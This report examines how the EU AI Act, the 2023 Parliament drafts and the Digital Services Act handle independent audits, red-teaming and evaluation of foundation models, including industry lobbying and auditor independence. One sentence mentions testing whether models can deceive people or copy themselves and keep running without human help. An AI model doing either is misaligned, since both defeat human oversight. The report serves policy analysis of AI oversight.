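# Third-party audits of foundation models in the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

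## What counts as a third-party audit, and how does the EU check products?

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Part of it covers foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which companies train on broad data and which can serve many tasks. The final law calls them general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. In 2023, members of the European Parliament proposed that people outside these companies should check the models. The final law and the Code of Practice include only part of that proposal. The Code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that companies can use to show they comply with the law.

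"External vetting", a phrase from the 2023 negotiations, is a loose term for such checks. It covers at least four activities, and a company could go through one without the others.

### Four kinds of check

*Red-teaming*, or adversarial testing, means deliberately trying to make a model fail. Before a company releases a large language model, for example, testers might try to get it to give instructions for making a weapon or to leak private data. The result is a list of weaknesses. The company's own staff can do this work, so it counts as a third-party check only when outsiders take part.

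*External evaluation* is a broader term. People outside the company test the model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, using methods such as red-teaming. Usually nobody has decided beforehand which result would count as a failure.

In EU product law, a *conformity assessment* is the procedure by which a maker shows, before selling a product, that it meets the legal requirements. For some products, a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised, must take part. An *external audit* is an independent check against stated requirements that ends in a finding on whether the company or its model meets them. Auditors often examine the company as much as the product, for example by checking whether the company follows its own risk procedures or reports incidents on time.

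Red-teaming and evaluation produce evidence about a model, while notified bodies and auditors judge compliance. A company can therefore pass an audit even if no outsider has ever tested its model, and alarming findings about a model do not necessarily mean that its maker has broken a rule.

| Check | Who does it | Against what standard | Who pays | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | The provider's staff, or outsiders it invites | None fixed; the aim is to find weaknesses | Usually the provider | The provider, which decides what to publish |
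| External evaluation | Researchers, specialist firms or government institutes | Tests that the evaluator chooses or agrees with the provider | The provider, a funder or a government | The evaluator and the provider; publication depends on their terms |
| Conformity assessment by a notified body | A body that a member state has authorised | Legal requirements, usually by way of technical standards | The provider | The provider, and authorities on request; buyers see a CE mark |
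| External audit, as EU platform law requires it | An independent firm that the provider selects | Duties in the law and in codes the provider has signed | The provider | The Commission and national regulators, then the public |

### How the EU checks products

Manufacturers check most goods on the EU market themselves, a procedure legally called *internal control*. EU product law follows a common template, the New Legislative Framework. Legislators write the essential requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies turn them into technical standards. If a manufacturer follows those standards, its product is legally presumed to comply. The manufacturer tests the product, compiles the technical documentation and puts the CE mark on the product, which can then circulate in every member state. National market surveillance authorities intervene afterwards if something looks wrong.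 Notified bodies check a minority of products, generally the more dangerous ones, such as many medical devices.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the first draft of the AI Act, applied this template to AI. It placed the heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, the companies that develop these systems and place them on the market. It required them to meet standards for data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and to complete a conformity assessment before sale.

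Article 43 set out who would assess each system. Where the AI was a safety component of a product that already needed a third-party check, the existing procedure for that product would cover the AI as well. For stand-alone systems, the Commission listed eight areas in an annex. In seven of them, including education, hiring, credit scoring, policing, border control and the courts, providers would assess themselves. The remaining area was biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The Commission said in its explanatory memorandum that these systems would undergo third-party assessment. But under Article 43, a provider that had applied the official technical standards could choose to assess itself or use a notified body. Outside assessment was compulsory only if the provider had not fully applied the standards or if none existed.

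The Commission limited the role of notified bodies "at least in an initial phase" because they would need time to build capacity. It said that professional certifiers knew more about product safety than about risks to fundamental rights, and that "expertise for auditing is only now being accumulated". In its public consultation, more than half of those who gave a view on enforcement, especially business associations, favoured self-assessment before sale and enforcement afterwards. Cost looks like a weaker reason, since the Commission estimated verification at €3,000 to €7,500 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 2 to 4 percent of the price. The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows that providers in the same seven areas still use internal control under the final law.

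The 2021 draft required any notified body that took part to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body also had to carry liability insurance and keep what it learned confidential. The Commission and the other member states had a month to object to a new body before it could start work. The provider could still choose which notified body to hire.

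### A model with many uses

These checks depend on a product's "intended purpose", which is the use that its maker specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Commission used this purpose to set its risk classes, and a provider needs to know it before setting a pass mark for tests. A firm that sells software for screening job applications can decide in advance how large an error rate, or how large a gap between men and women, it will accept. The developer of the foundation model underneath does not know whether customers will use it for job applications, recipes or computer code. The developer therefore has no obvious threshold to set, and a notified body would have nothing definite to certify.

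The 2021 proposal addressed such developers only in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. Under that recital, suppliers of "pre-trained models", software and data should cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies that build AI systems. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the political deal of December 2023, attributes this limited treatment to the models of the time. The Commission had in mind narrow models, each trained for one task such as classifying images, and expected the companies building AI systems to get whatever information they needed from the supplier. That expectation is reasonable when a buyer commissions a model for its own product, but less so when thousands of firms build on the same model and none has much leverage over its developer.

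### The yearly audit of large platforms

By late 2022 the EU had enacted a different kind of check in the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms and places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Designation is based on size and does not imply wrongdoing, as Rijo notes in *Explaining VLOP* (2026). It also doesn't depend on a service's intended purpose, so this approach is easier to apply to a general-purpose model than product law is.

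Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Independent audit*, requires each of these providers to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor assesses compliance with the DSA's due-diligence duties and with any codes of conduct the provider has joined. The provider selects the auditor but cannot choose a firm that has sold it related non-audit services in the previous 12 months. The firm may not audit the provider for more than ten consecutive years or charge a fee that depends on the result. The provider must give the auditor access to its data and premises. The auditor then gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and adds recommendations unless the opinion is "positive". The provider has a month to say how it will respond to them, and it may decline a recommendation if it gives its reasons.

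The reports go to the Commission and national regulators. The provider must also publish the audit report three months after the audit ends, according to *Digital Services Act*, EUR-Lex's official summary of the audit rules. Scott and Jahangir (2026) call the DSA documents legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, and announce a search tool to help people navigate them.

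The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) added more detailed rules. Auditors must reach "reasonable assurance", which means high but not absolute confidence that they have missed nothing of substance. They can question staff and access test environments. They must also base their audit criteria on the benchmarks that the platform itself uses to monitor its compliance, a requirement that caused problems.

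The people who negotiated the AI Act in 2023 had no audit reports from this system to learn from. Platforms published the first ones at the end of 2024, after the AI Act had become law. By a simple count, the auditors often found fault. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (published in Compact, a magazine with links to KPMG, one of the auditing firms) reports that all 19 audits in 2024 except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. In 2025, 19 of 21 platforms received a negative opinion.

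The results were different for the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to public health or civic debate. Of the duties in the DSA, this is the closest to what an auditor of foundation models would have to judge. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) found that X was the only platform in the first round to receive any negative conclusion on it. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits, and the auditors mostly confirmed that a risk process existed on paper. For four platforms, they gave no opinion on these duties because the Commission was already investigating.

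*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that EY, in its audit of Facebook, copied the wording of the law as its audit criteria and added the company's own definitions where it had them. Facebook, for instance, defined a user who "frequently" posts illegal content as one with seven infringements in a year. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give an opinion on the design and operation of the algorithms. Holznagel argues that the rules do not excuse this, because Article 37 of the DSA requires a check against the law, not against the platform's reading of it. Auditors who interpreted the law for themselves would sometimes disagree, which Holznagel considers an advantage. Albert puts more weight on the lack of settled benchmarks, which left auditors to choose between a subjective judgment and a cautious one.

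X's auditor, FTI Consulting, did make the judgment, but X rejected its recommendations on systemic risk. According to Albert, X hired BDO for the following year. BDO gave no conclusion on any matter the Commission was investigating. A company that picks and pays its auditor can evidently replace a critical one, even under rules that forbid fees tied to the audit's result.

The DSA's audit requirement now applies directly to an AI company. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, with extra duties to meet by the end of December, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT had 159.1 million EU users, as Rijo reported in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Under the timetable in the EUR-Lex summary, an auditor has to finish the first audit by about the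 end of 2027. That audit will cover ChatGPT's duties under the DSA, not the AI Act's rules for the underlying model.

### How an EU law gets made, and what the Council wanted in 2022

After the Commission proposes a law of this kind, the Parliament and the Council amend it "on equal footing", according to the briefing *Artificial intelligence act*. Voters elect the Parliament's members directly, and the Council consists of ministers from the member states' governments. A different government chairs the Council every six months. This rotating presidency drafts compromises among the governments and later negotiates on their behalf. Once both bodies have a position, the Parliament's lead negotiators and the presidency work towards a single text in closed meetings called *trilogues*, in which the Commission also takes part. The Parliament and the Council then vote formally on any agreed text.

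The Council reached its position on the AI Act after four presidencies. Slovenia's draft explicitly excluded general-purpose AI, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, and France's added a new title to cover it. The Czech presidency prepared the final version, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). Ministers adopted the Council's position on 6 December 2022, days after ChatGPT launched.

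The Council's text covered general-purpose AI *systems*, not models. If such a system might be put to a high-risk use, alone or as a component, its provider would have to meet the requirements for high-risk AI. Because these systems have no intended purpose, the drafters added that any mention of one should mean the system's *possible* high-risk uses. The Commission was to decide how the requirements would work in practice within 18 months of the law's entry into force, through an implementing act, a follow-up rule on which the member states kept the final say. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* interprets this deferral as a way to avoid a clash between governments that increasingly disagreed.

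Article 4b(3) of the Council's text prescribed internal control, so providers would assess their own systems without review by a notified body. Providers would also have to keep technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years and give companies building on their systems the information those companies needed to comply.

Article 4c let a provider avoid all these duties by excluding every high-risk use in its instructions. The same analysis concludes that providers could have avoided regulation through their use policies. That may be slightly overstated, because the exclusion had to be in good faith and did not apply if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse. That condition could have been hard to meet for a chatbot open to the public.

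The Council could not open trilogues on this text until the Parliament also had a position, according to the Council's press release *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022). The Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 and added a separate article on foundation models, Article 28b, according to a later Council paper.

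## What did the European Parliament propose in 2023?

Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led the Parliament's work on the AI Act. On 14 March 2023, they presented a plan that would have required providers of general-purpose AI to undergo external audits. The article that the full Parliament adopted in June does not mention audits, and it mentions independent experts only as an example of an appropriate method.

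### The audit plan of March

Parliament's plan covered any AI system that a company trains on broad data, designs for "generality of output" and can adapt to many tasks. *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly* (Meyer, 2023), drawing on reporting by the news site Euractiv, said OpenAI would have had to let outsiders audit GPT-4's performance, predictability, safety and interpretability (how well people can understand how a model reaches its outputs). Providers would also have had to document the risks they could not mitigate and to find and reduce biases in their training data. A company that substantially modified such a system would have taken on the same duties.

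Around the same time, Benifei and Tudorache proposed classing AI systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Axel Voss of the centre-right European People's Party objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". Most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, so the label alone would not have required an outside assessor, and the audits were an additional demand.

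### From March to June

Twelve members of the Parliament working on the AI Act, including Benifei, Tudorache and Voss, then signed an open letter, which SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) dates to 17 April. The signatories came from five political groups and were responding to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had called for a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI. They shared some of its concerns but rejected its "more alarmist statements".

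In their letter *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*, Members of the European Parliament described the AI Act as a tool for specific high-risk uses and promised an additional set of rules "specifically tailored to foundation models". They asked companies to be more open with regulators, and asked the presidents of the Commission and the United States to convene a global summit. They did not mention audits or outside experts, but this doesn't prove they had dropped the idea, because the letter was a political appeal with hardly any detail on the rules.

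Two days later, the negotiators met to confirm an agreement but ended up in a technical discussion of general-purpose AI (Euractiv, *MEPs close in on rules for general purpose AI, foundation models*, 2023). They postponed a committee vote planned for 26 April. A revised text circulated the next day and treated foundation models separately from other general-purpose AI.

The political groups reached a deal on 27 April. According to Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*, the only significant last-minute change to this part of the text concerned generative AI. The softer wording on experts was therefore probably in place by about 20 April, but the press reports do not give the exact clause at each stage.

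Two committees approved the text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions (Wodecki, *EU AI Act Passes Key Vote, Adds Rules for Foundation Models*, 2023). The full Parliament approved it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and sent the matter back to committee for negotiations with the Council, according to *Artificial intelligence act*.

| Subject | March plan, as the press reported it | Text of June 2023 |
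|---|---|---|
| What it covers | General-purpose AI systems | Foundation models |
| Performance, predictability, safety, interpretability | External audits | "Appropriate methods", for example evaluation with independent experts |
| Risks the provider cannot mitigate | The provider documents them | The provider documents them and lists them in an EU database |
| Bias in training data | The provider identifies and mitigates it | The provider examines its data for bias and mitigates it |
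| Benchmarks | New international compliance benchmarks | The provider takes official benchmarking guidance into account |
| A company that substantially modifies a system | Takes on the duties of a high-risk provider | Takes them on only if the change makes the system high-risk |

Most of the March plan survived in some form, but the audits changed the most. Some of that change may come from the reporting, because "external audits" could be a journalist's shorthand for a longer, more qualified clause.

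### Two readings of Article 28b

Article 28b of the text that the European Parliament adopted would have applied to every foundation model on the EU market, regardless of its size and whether the provider sold it as a service, built it into a product or released it under an open-source licence. The provider would have had to comply before release. Two points in the article's second paragraph mention outsiders.

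Under point (a), a provider had to demonstrate that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It had to do so "with appropriate methods such as with the involvement of independent experts". Under point (c), it had to design the model to achieve "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity. These levels had to be assessed through appropriate methods, "such as model evaluation with the involvement of independent experts ...". The audit clause in the March plan very likely became point (c), which includes all four qualities that auditors would have examined.

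These points could arguably be read as requiring providers to involve outsiders. Providers had to use "appropriate" methods and take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If leading companies routinely let outside testers examine their models before release, a provider that relied only on its own staff might have struggled to defend that choice. Involving independent experts is also the only method that the drafters named in point (a).

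The grammar supports the other reading, that the experts illustrate good practice. "Such as" introduces examples, so a provider that used a different appropriate method would have complied. Point (c) mentions the experts only as part of "model evaluation", one of three example methods. When the drafters wanted a particular step, they required it explicitly, as they did in the same paragraph with the duties to "establish a quality management system" and register the model.

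In recital 60h, the Parliament described the checks on foundation models as "internal assessments" and again put "such as" before independent evaluators. In recital 62, it added that suppliers of AI components "may voluntarily apply" for a third-party conformity assessment. Article 28b therefore gave providers a reason to bring in outside evaluators but did not require them to.

Most readers at the time seem to have taken it this way. Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by the law firm Covington, covered both points in the committee's version without mentioning experts. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre that studies foundation models, listed third-party auditing as one of the things its own compromise proposal would add to the Parliament's text.

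In July, Brakel and Uuk (2023) asked in *FLI Position Paper* for a compulsory assessment by a notified body, though they could have wanted that even if they thought outside experts were already mandatory. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft, by contrast, asked governments to delete the references to independent experts, so the company evidently expected the phrase to have some effect.

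### What the text left open

Even a provider that did bring in experts would have found little in Article 28b about how the check should work.

- The article has no procedure for choosing or approving experts and no definition of "independent". In practice the provider would have picked them, and a consultant who already did other work for the company might have qualified.
- Experts had no right of access to the model, its training data or the provider's staff. Elsewhere, in Article 28, the Parliament did require providers to give "technical access or other assistance" to companies that built a foundation model directly into a high-risk system. Experts would have had to negotiate their own terms.
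- The standard was "appropriate levels" of each quality, to be filled in later by technical standards and benchmarking guidance. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* (2023), a set of recommendations by academics and activists, named "generally acknowledged state of the art" as one of the vague terms that legislators should clarify.
- The experts did not have to write a report, and the provider did not have to publish their findings or send them to an authority.
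- A bad result had no set consequence. A model that fell short could not lawfully go on sale, but the provider made that judgment itself. Authorities could step in afterwards, with fines of up to €10 million or 2 percent of annual turnover in the version before the May committee vote, according to Digital Watch's *EU Parliament finalises text of AI Act ahead of key committee vote* (2023).

The EU had already settled most of these matters for large platforms in the 2022 Digital Services Act, so the Parliament could have copied those rules.

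### Duties that would have produced evidence

The Parliament's text dealt only lightly with experts, but it placed substantial obligations on providers of foundation models. The law firm Fieldfisher called these obligations "extremely far-reaching and complex", and Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, counted 22 requirements. Three of the duties in Article 28b would have helped anyone who wanted to check a model later.

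The Parliament's proposal would have required each provider of a foundation model to have a quality management system, meaning internal procedures for following the rules and recording that it had done so. The Parliament allowed providers "to experiment" in how they met this duty, presumably because nobody had yet built such a system for foundation models.

Providers would also have had to write "extensive technical documentation" and instructions for the companies building on their models, and keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years. When a notified body assesses a high-risk AI system, it examines the same quality management system and technical documentation. Article 28b would have made providers prepare the material for an outside assessment without requiring the assessment itself. Brakel and Uuk's proposal would have added that requirement.

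The third duty was to register the model in an EU database. The entry had to describe the model's capabilities and limitations, its foreseeable risks and what the provider had done about them. For any risk that remained, the provider had to explain why it could not be mitigated. The entry also had to cover the computing power used in training and the model's performance on public or industry benchmarks. Stanford CRFM later proposed changing that "or" to "and", which would have stopped providers from choosing the kind that suited them.

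The day after the plenary vote, Bommasani and colleagues published scores for ten providers on 12 of the 22 requirements, with up to four points for each requirement. Only the open-source project Hugging Face/BigScience reached 75 percent of the maximum, while AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic scored below 25 percent. None of the ten explained why their remaining risks could not be mitigated. The researchers still considered compliance feasible because taking the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face/BigScience's scores on each requirement gave 42 points out of 48.

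Their study also showed the limits of assessing a company without access to it. They left out the other ten requirements, including some of the most substantive, because they could not assess them meaningfully from public information. Registration would have made more information public, but readers of the database would still have depended on the provider's own description of its model.

### Why the audits became an example

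The Parliament's reason, given in recital 60h, was that for foundation models "expertise in conformity assessment is lacking and third-party auditing methods are still ...". Developers were working on methods such as red-teaming and model evaluation, which the Parliament thought could "fulfil in part the objective of auditing". It wanted the Commission and a new AI Office to monitor and periodically reassess the rules for these models.

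The Commission had made a similar argument in 2021, when it limited the role of notified bodies. Bommasani and colleagues give the claim some independent support, since they also found no settled evaluation standards and listed the lack of an auditing ecosystem among the main obstacles. But the EU had already required yearly audits of large platforms despite a shortage of methods. It could have set a later start date for audits of foundation models, or told the AI Office to develop the methods. The recital explains why the Parliament might hesitate to require audits immediately, but it is a less convincing reason to omit them entirely.

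The change of category probably also mattered. In March the negotiators were adapting the high-risk rules to general-purpose AI. By June they had written a separate regime, and recital 60g stated that its duties "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems". A separate regime was easier for someone like Voss to accept, and under the April deal nearly all the groups gave up the right to table alternative amendments. A compulsory audit would have fitted poorly with models that the Parliament had just declared not to be high-risk. This is an inference from the texts and their timing, and no negotiator is on record giving this reason.

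Corporate Europe Observatory puts more weight on lobbying. Members of the Parliament registered 67 meetings on AI in March 2023, more than in any other month that year. About two-thirds of the year's meetings were with companies and trade associations. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who signed the April letter, told the Observatory that Microsoft staff had pressed for voluntary commitments and that OpenAI had asked for "flexibility". In the following months the Parliament dropped the idea of high-risk rules for all general-purpose AI, and the Observatory concludes that the lobbying appears to have worked.

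The timing fits, but the evidence concerns the high-risk label more than the audits. Members do not have to disclose what lobbyists tell them, and the group could not obtain records of most of these conversations. The group cites specific requests about outside experts from Microsoft and the US government, but these date from the trilogues, after the Parliament had already made the experts' involvement optional. Microsoft wanted to remove even this optional role, and the US government suggested in August 2023 that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

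## Who argued for and against outside checks in 2023?

The trilogues began after the Parliament's vote in June 2023, and companies, trade associations, campaigners and researchers sent the negotiators papers throughout the summer and autumn. They first responded to Article 28b. In October many also responded to an idea from Spain, which then held the Council presidency, to create a stricter tier for "very capable" foundation models, with outside testers and independent auditors. Even Google accepted that foundation models benefit from risk assessment. The argument was over whether the law should require developers to let outsiders do part of it.

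### Five proposals for outside checks

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, called for a third-party conformity assessment of every foundation model before release in *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023). Brakel and Uuk, writing for the Future of Life Institute, wanted accredited auditors to certify general-purpose AI systems before deployment.

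Other proposals were narrower. *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023) asked for independent evaluation only of "frontier models", the most capable foundation models. RCG (Riesgos Catastróficos Globales) works on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Stanford CRFM proposed external audits only for models with a large demonstrated effect on society. It described its plan as possible common ground between the negotiators, not as its ideal law.

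In *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), the European AI Forum and three AI companies, including the German developer Aleph Alpha, criticised the Spanish plan and made their own proposal for outside checks on "closed" models, meaning those whose developers do not publish the model and its risk documentation.

| Proposal | Which models | Who checks | When | What follows |
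|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | All foundation models, with possible exemptions for some public-benefit models | Notified bodies, with accredited auditors | Before release; vetted researchers continue afterwards | Serious problems delay or block full release |
| Brakel and Uuk | All general-purpose AI systems | Notified bodies and accredited auditors | Before deployment | No deployment without a certificate |
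| Bas | Frontier models, initially those above 10^24 arithmetic operations in training | Independent experts | During development and after deployment | Results help decide whether the model can go on sale |
| Stanford CRFM | Models with high societal impact | Auditors that the AI Office has certified | Left open | Left open |
| European AI Forum | Closed models | Red-teamers that the AI Office has vetted, and independent auditors | Red-teaming before market entry, audits after it | Red-team results go to the AI Office |

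### Unsettled methods

Google made a detailed case against compulsory outside testing in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, a non-paper (an informal position paper) of October 2023. It said that the industry had no settled standards for red-teaming, and that developers had not agreed how much access to give testers, which kinds of weakness to look for or how to disclose what they found. Lewiatan, a Polish business confederation, had made a similar complaint that June in its recommendations, *EU AI Act* (2023), saying that the public benchmarks in the Parliament's text were "only just emerging".

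This was a fair description of the field in 2023, and Bommasani and colleagues had found much the same. It counts most heavily against pass-or-fail audits, because without an agreed threshold, one auditor might approve a model that another would reject. Bas wanted standardised evaluations that depended as little as possible on the judgment of the auditor or the company. They would focus on dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can deceive people, or copy itself and keep running without human help. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed an EU benchmarking institute to develop tests and thresholds. Both replies depended on work that still had to be done, so they don't show that auditors could have started certifying models straight away.

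The immaturity of testing methods is a weaker objection to evaluation without a pass mark, because it hampers a company's own testers as much as outsiders. Google itself suggested internal red-teaming. It also wanted performance tests rather than computing power to determine which models belonged in the top tier, though it admitted that such tests were "not commonly established".

Advocates of outside checks could also cite EU product law in reply. The Commission's 2021 draft had treated the lack of a standard for biometric identification systems as a reason to bring in a notified body. Brakel and Uuk named those systems as the precedent for their proposal. By the same logic, the lack of standards for foundation models in 2023 was a reason for outside assessment.

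### A shortage of testers

Google also doubted that there were enough qualified people to carry out the evaluations. Lewiatan had raised the same concern about Article 28b, saying that companies would struggle to comply because the market lacked independent experts.

In *AI Act trilogues* (2023), DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose members include Google, Microsoft and Meta, noted that some sectors already faced bottlenecks because notified bodies lacked capacity. It added that problems with product assessments had forced the Commission to propose delaying the rules on medical devices by at least three and a half years. DIGITALEUROPE was discussing high-risk products, not foundation models, but the example shows what can happen when a law requires more assessors than exist.

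Article 28b covered all foundation models, including small ones that anyone could download. Stability AI's *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models* pointed out that independent researchers and hobbyists shared thousands of open models, many of them slight modifications of an existing one. Stability AI developed open models itself and had an interest in how they were regulated, but it's hard to see how any pool of experts could have examined thousands of models.

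The top tier would have been far smaller. Bas counted seven models above the proposed computing threshold, and Corporate Europe Observatory cites an estimate by The Future Society, a policy organisation, that about ten providers would fall into the "very capable" category. Even if a shortage made it impossible to check thousands of models, checks on about ten companies might still have been possible.

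This objection applied more strongly to the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal, because its assessment would have covered every foundation model unless the AI Office granted an exemption. The institute suggested that regulators could hire independent experts while their own staff learned the work, much as the US Food and Drug Administration had built expertise by examining products before sale. It also wanted vetted researchers to have access to models and legal protection when they tested them in good faith, which would widen the pool of testers beyond professional auditors. These measures could plausibly build capacity over several years, but the institute did not explain how notified bodies would cope with the first wave of models.

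### Trade secrets and rival companies

Google worried that a tester who worked for several developers would learn the secrets of competing companies, and that attackers could exploit any weaknesses that were published. It also considered red-teaming results valuable proprietary information. Google therefore suggested that the law should require companies to disclose their red-teaming methods and procedures instead of their results.

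The Ada Lovelace Institute responded mainly by proposing *structured access*, in which outsiders use the model through a controlled interface and the developer limits how they can use, modify or copy it. This protects fairly well against leaks of the model itself, but less well against leaks of what testers learn, since the institute also wanted auditors to have full access to the interface and the data. Stanford CRFM proposed that the AI Office decide the level of access case by case, after consulting the provider and the auditors.

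Google's point about publishing weaknesses is sound, but it concerns who sees the test results, not who runs the tests. The European AI Forum's plan would have sent the results to the AI Office, and Bas wanted evaluators to report to the AI Office and the Commission. Neither proposal requires a public list of ways to break a model.

The advocates could meet most of the objection about rival companies by borrowing the independence and confidentiality rules that the Commission had already drafted for notified bodies. The shortage of testers would still leave a confidentiality problem, because if only a handful of people are qualified, the same ones will probably see confidential information from every leading developer.

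### Self-assessment and the use of a model

Google argued that the AI Act belonged to product safety law, in which companies assess themselves and regulators check whether they did it properly. It saw no "concrete risk" from foundation models, however capable, that would justify a different approach.

This reflected the industry's broader view that risk depends on how someone uses a model. Microsoft had asked the Commission in March 2023 to focus on applications, not the technology, according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. Bitkom (2023), a position paper by the German digital industry association, gave the example of a developer who builds both a skin cancer detector and a tool for screening job applicants on one foundation model. The detector needs to take skin colour into account, but the hiring tool must not. The provider of the underlying model cannot know which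 rule to apply, so its risk assessment would be worse than one by the company that builds the product.

This argument is strong when it comes to bias and fairness, and it would apply to an outside auditor as much as to the developer, but it doesn't cover every risk. An evaluator doesn't need to know what legitimate customers will do with a model to test whether it can help someone plan a cyberattack or make a chemical weapon. Brakel and Uuk mentioned a language model that chemists had adapted to synthesise molecules. More than 50 experts and institutions signed a report by the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation. According to TIME, the report argued that some harms, such as privacy violations during data collection, occur while a company is developing the model, and that rules for applications come too late to address them.

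Supporters of outside checks argued against leaving these tests to the developer alone. Brakel and Uuk thought private companies could not be trusted to police themselves when their systems had capabilities nobody had predicted, and Bas emphasised the conflict of interest. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which offered the most evidence, said that self-assessments and audits by contractors had consistently turned out worse than audits by accredited third parties or governments. It cited a review of research on auditor independence and a study of how competition corrupts business practices.

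This research came from other industries, but Google's case for self-assessment rested mainly on legal tradition. That tradition was mixed, since EU law already required notified bodies to assess some of the more dangerous products. The institute compared foundation models to the riskiest class of medical devices in the United States.

The same research also raises a problem for the institute's own proposal. Providers choose and pay their notified body, so an assessor could still have a commercial reason to be lenient. Accreditation reduces that pressure but does not remove it, and the first audits under the Digital Services Act later gave some reason for concern about auditors chosen by the companies they audit. The Ada Lovelace Institute did recognise that a single check before release was not enough, citing Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as an example of how companies can game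 one.

### Cost and Europe's own developers

European companies worried most about falling further behind the United States. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had advised the French developer Mistral AI since its founding, wrote that the AI Act's provisions on foundation models would in effect prohibit European large language models. *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, a critical account in Social Europe, says that O also ran Mistral's relations with the EU and played a key role in turning the French government against such rules. O and two business leaders, one of them the chairman of Airbus, started an open letter that 150 European companies signed. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the signatories feared "disproportionate compliance costs" and liability risks, and predicted a productivity gap between Europe and the United States.

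These statements concerned the rules for foundation models as a whole. The European AI Forum was more specific, saying in a joint statement with Aleph Alpha that the requirements in the Spanish plan would raise operating costs and delay companies' entry to the market. In November the French, German and Italian governments opposed binding rules for foundation models. Fortune (2023) suggested that the German and French positions had more to do with companies at home than with American ones.

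There was little evidence about what outside checks would cost. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023), 33 industry representatives urged the EU not to regulate European developers "out of existence" and warned of compliance costs of well over €300,000. That figure was for a firm of 50 employees putting one AI-enabled product on the market, so it does not measure the cost of an outside evaluation. DIGITALEUROPE had pointed out in October that the Commission's impact assessment did not cover rules for general-purpose AI. The negotiators therefore had no official cost estimate for those rules.

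Brakel and Uuk replied that investment, computing power and talent, not regulation, would decide Europe's future in AI. They wrote that OpenAI had 25 times the advanced computing capacity of the United Kingdom. They also compared AI with commercial aviation, where the risk of death fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008 while passenger traffic grew by 5 percent a year. The aviation comparison is not very convincing. It shows that strict safety rules can coexist with growth, but not that they help newcomers. Airlines were established businesses, and a start-up that already lacks money and computing power may be less able to absorb another cost.

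A narrower scope is a better answer to the objection. Bas argued that a separate tier would ease the burden on smaller providers and justify stricter duties for the few companies in it. Stability AI conceded that Article 28b might be feasible for a large company with a well-resourced compliance department, and cited OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train.

Stanford CRFM judged that each of its proposed disclosure duties would add minimal or "some" cost, and asked developers who complained about the burden to name the especially onerous items. It could not put a figure on the cost of the high-impact tier, which included the audits, but expected it to be small compared with the cost of building and running such models. These estimates were the judgments of researchers who knew the technology rather than calculations, and they left out legal staff.

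European business was also divided. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, wanted requirements for foundation models, according to Stanford CRFM. Brakel and Uuk argued that outside assessment would give more certainty to small firms that build products on someone else's model.

The complaint about delay is harder to answer because the two sides disagreed about whether delay was bad. A young company could lose customers to a rival if it had to wait a few months. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a slower release, starting with limited access for fewer people. It noted that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users while still in a test phase.

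The European AI Forum proposed exempting open models from outside checks if their developers published the model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use. The exemption would have helped smaller developers who chose to publish their work. Bas was willing to exempt small open models but objected to exempting frontier ones, because a developer can no longer control a model once anyone can download it and therefore needs to be especially confident that it is safe.

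### How independent?

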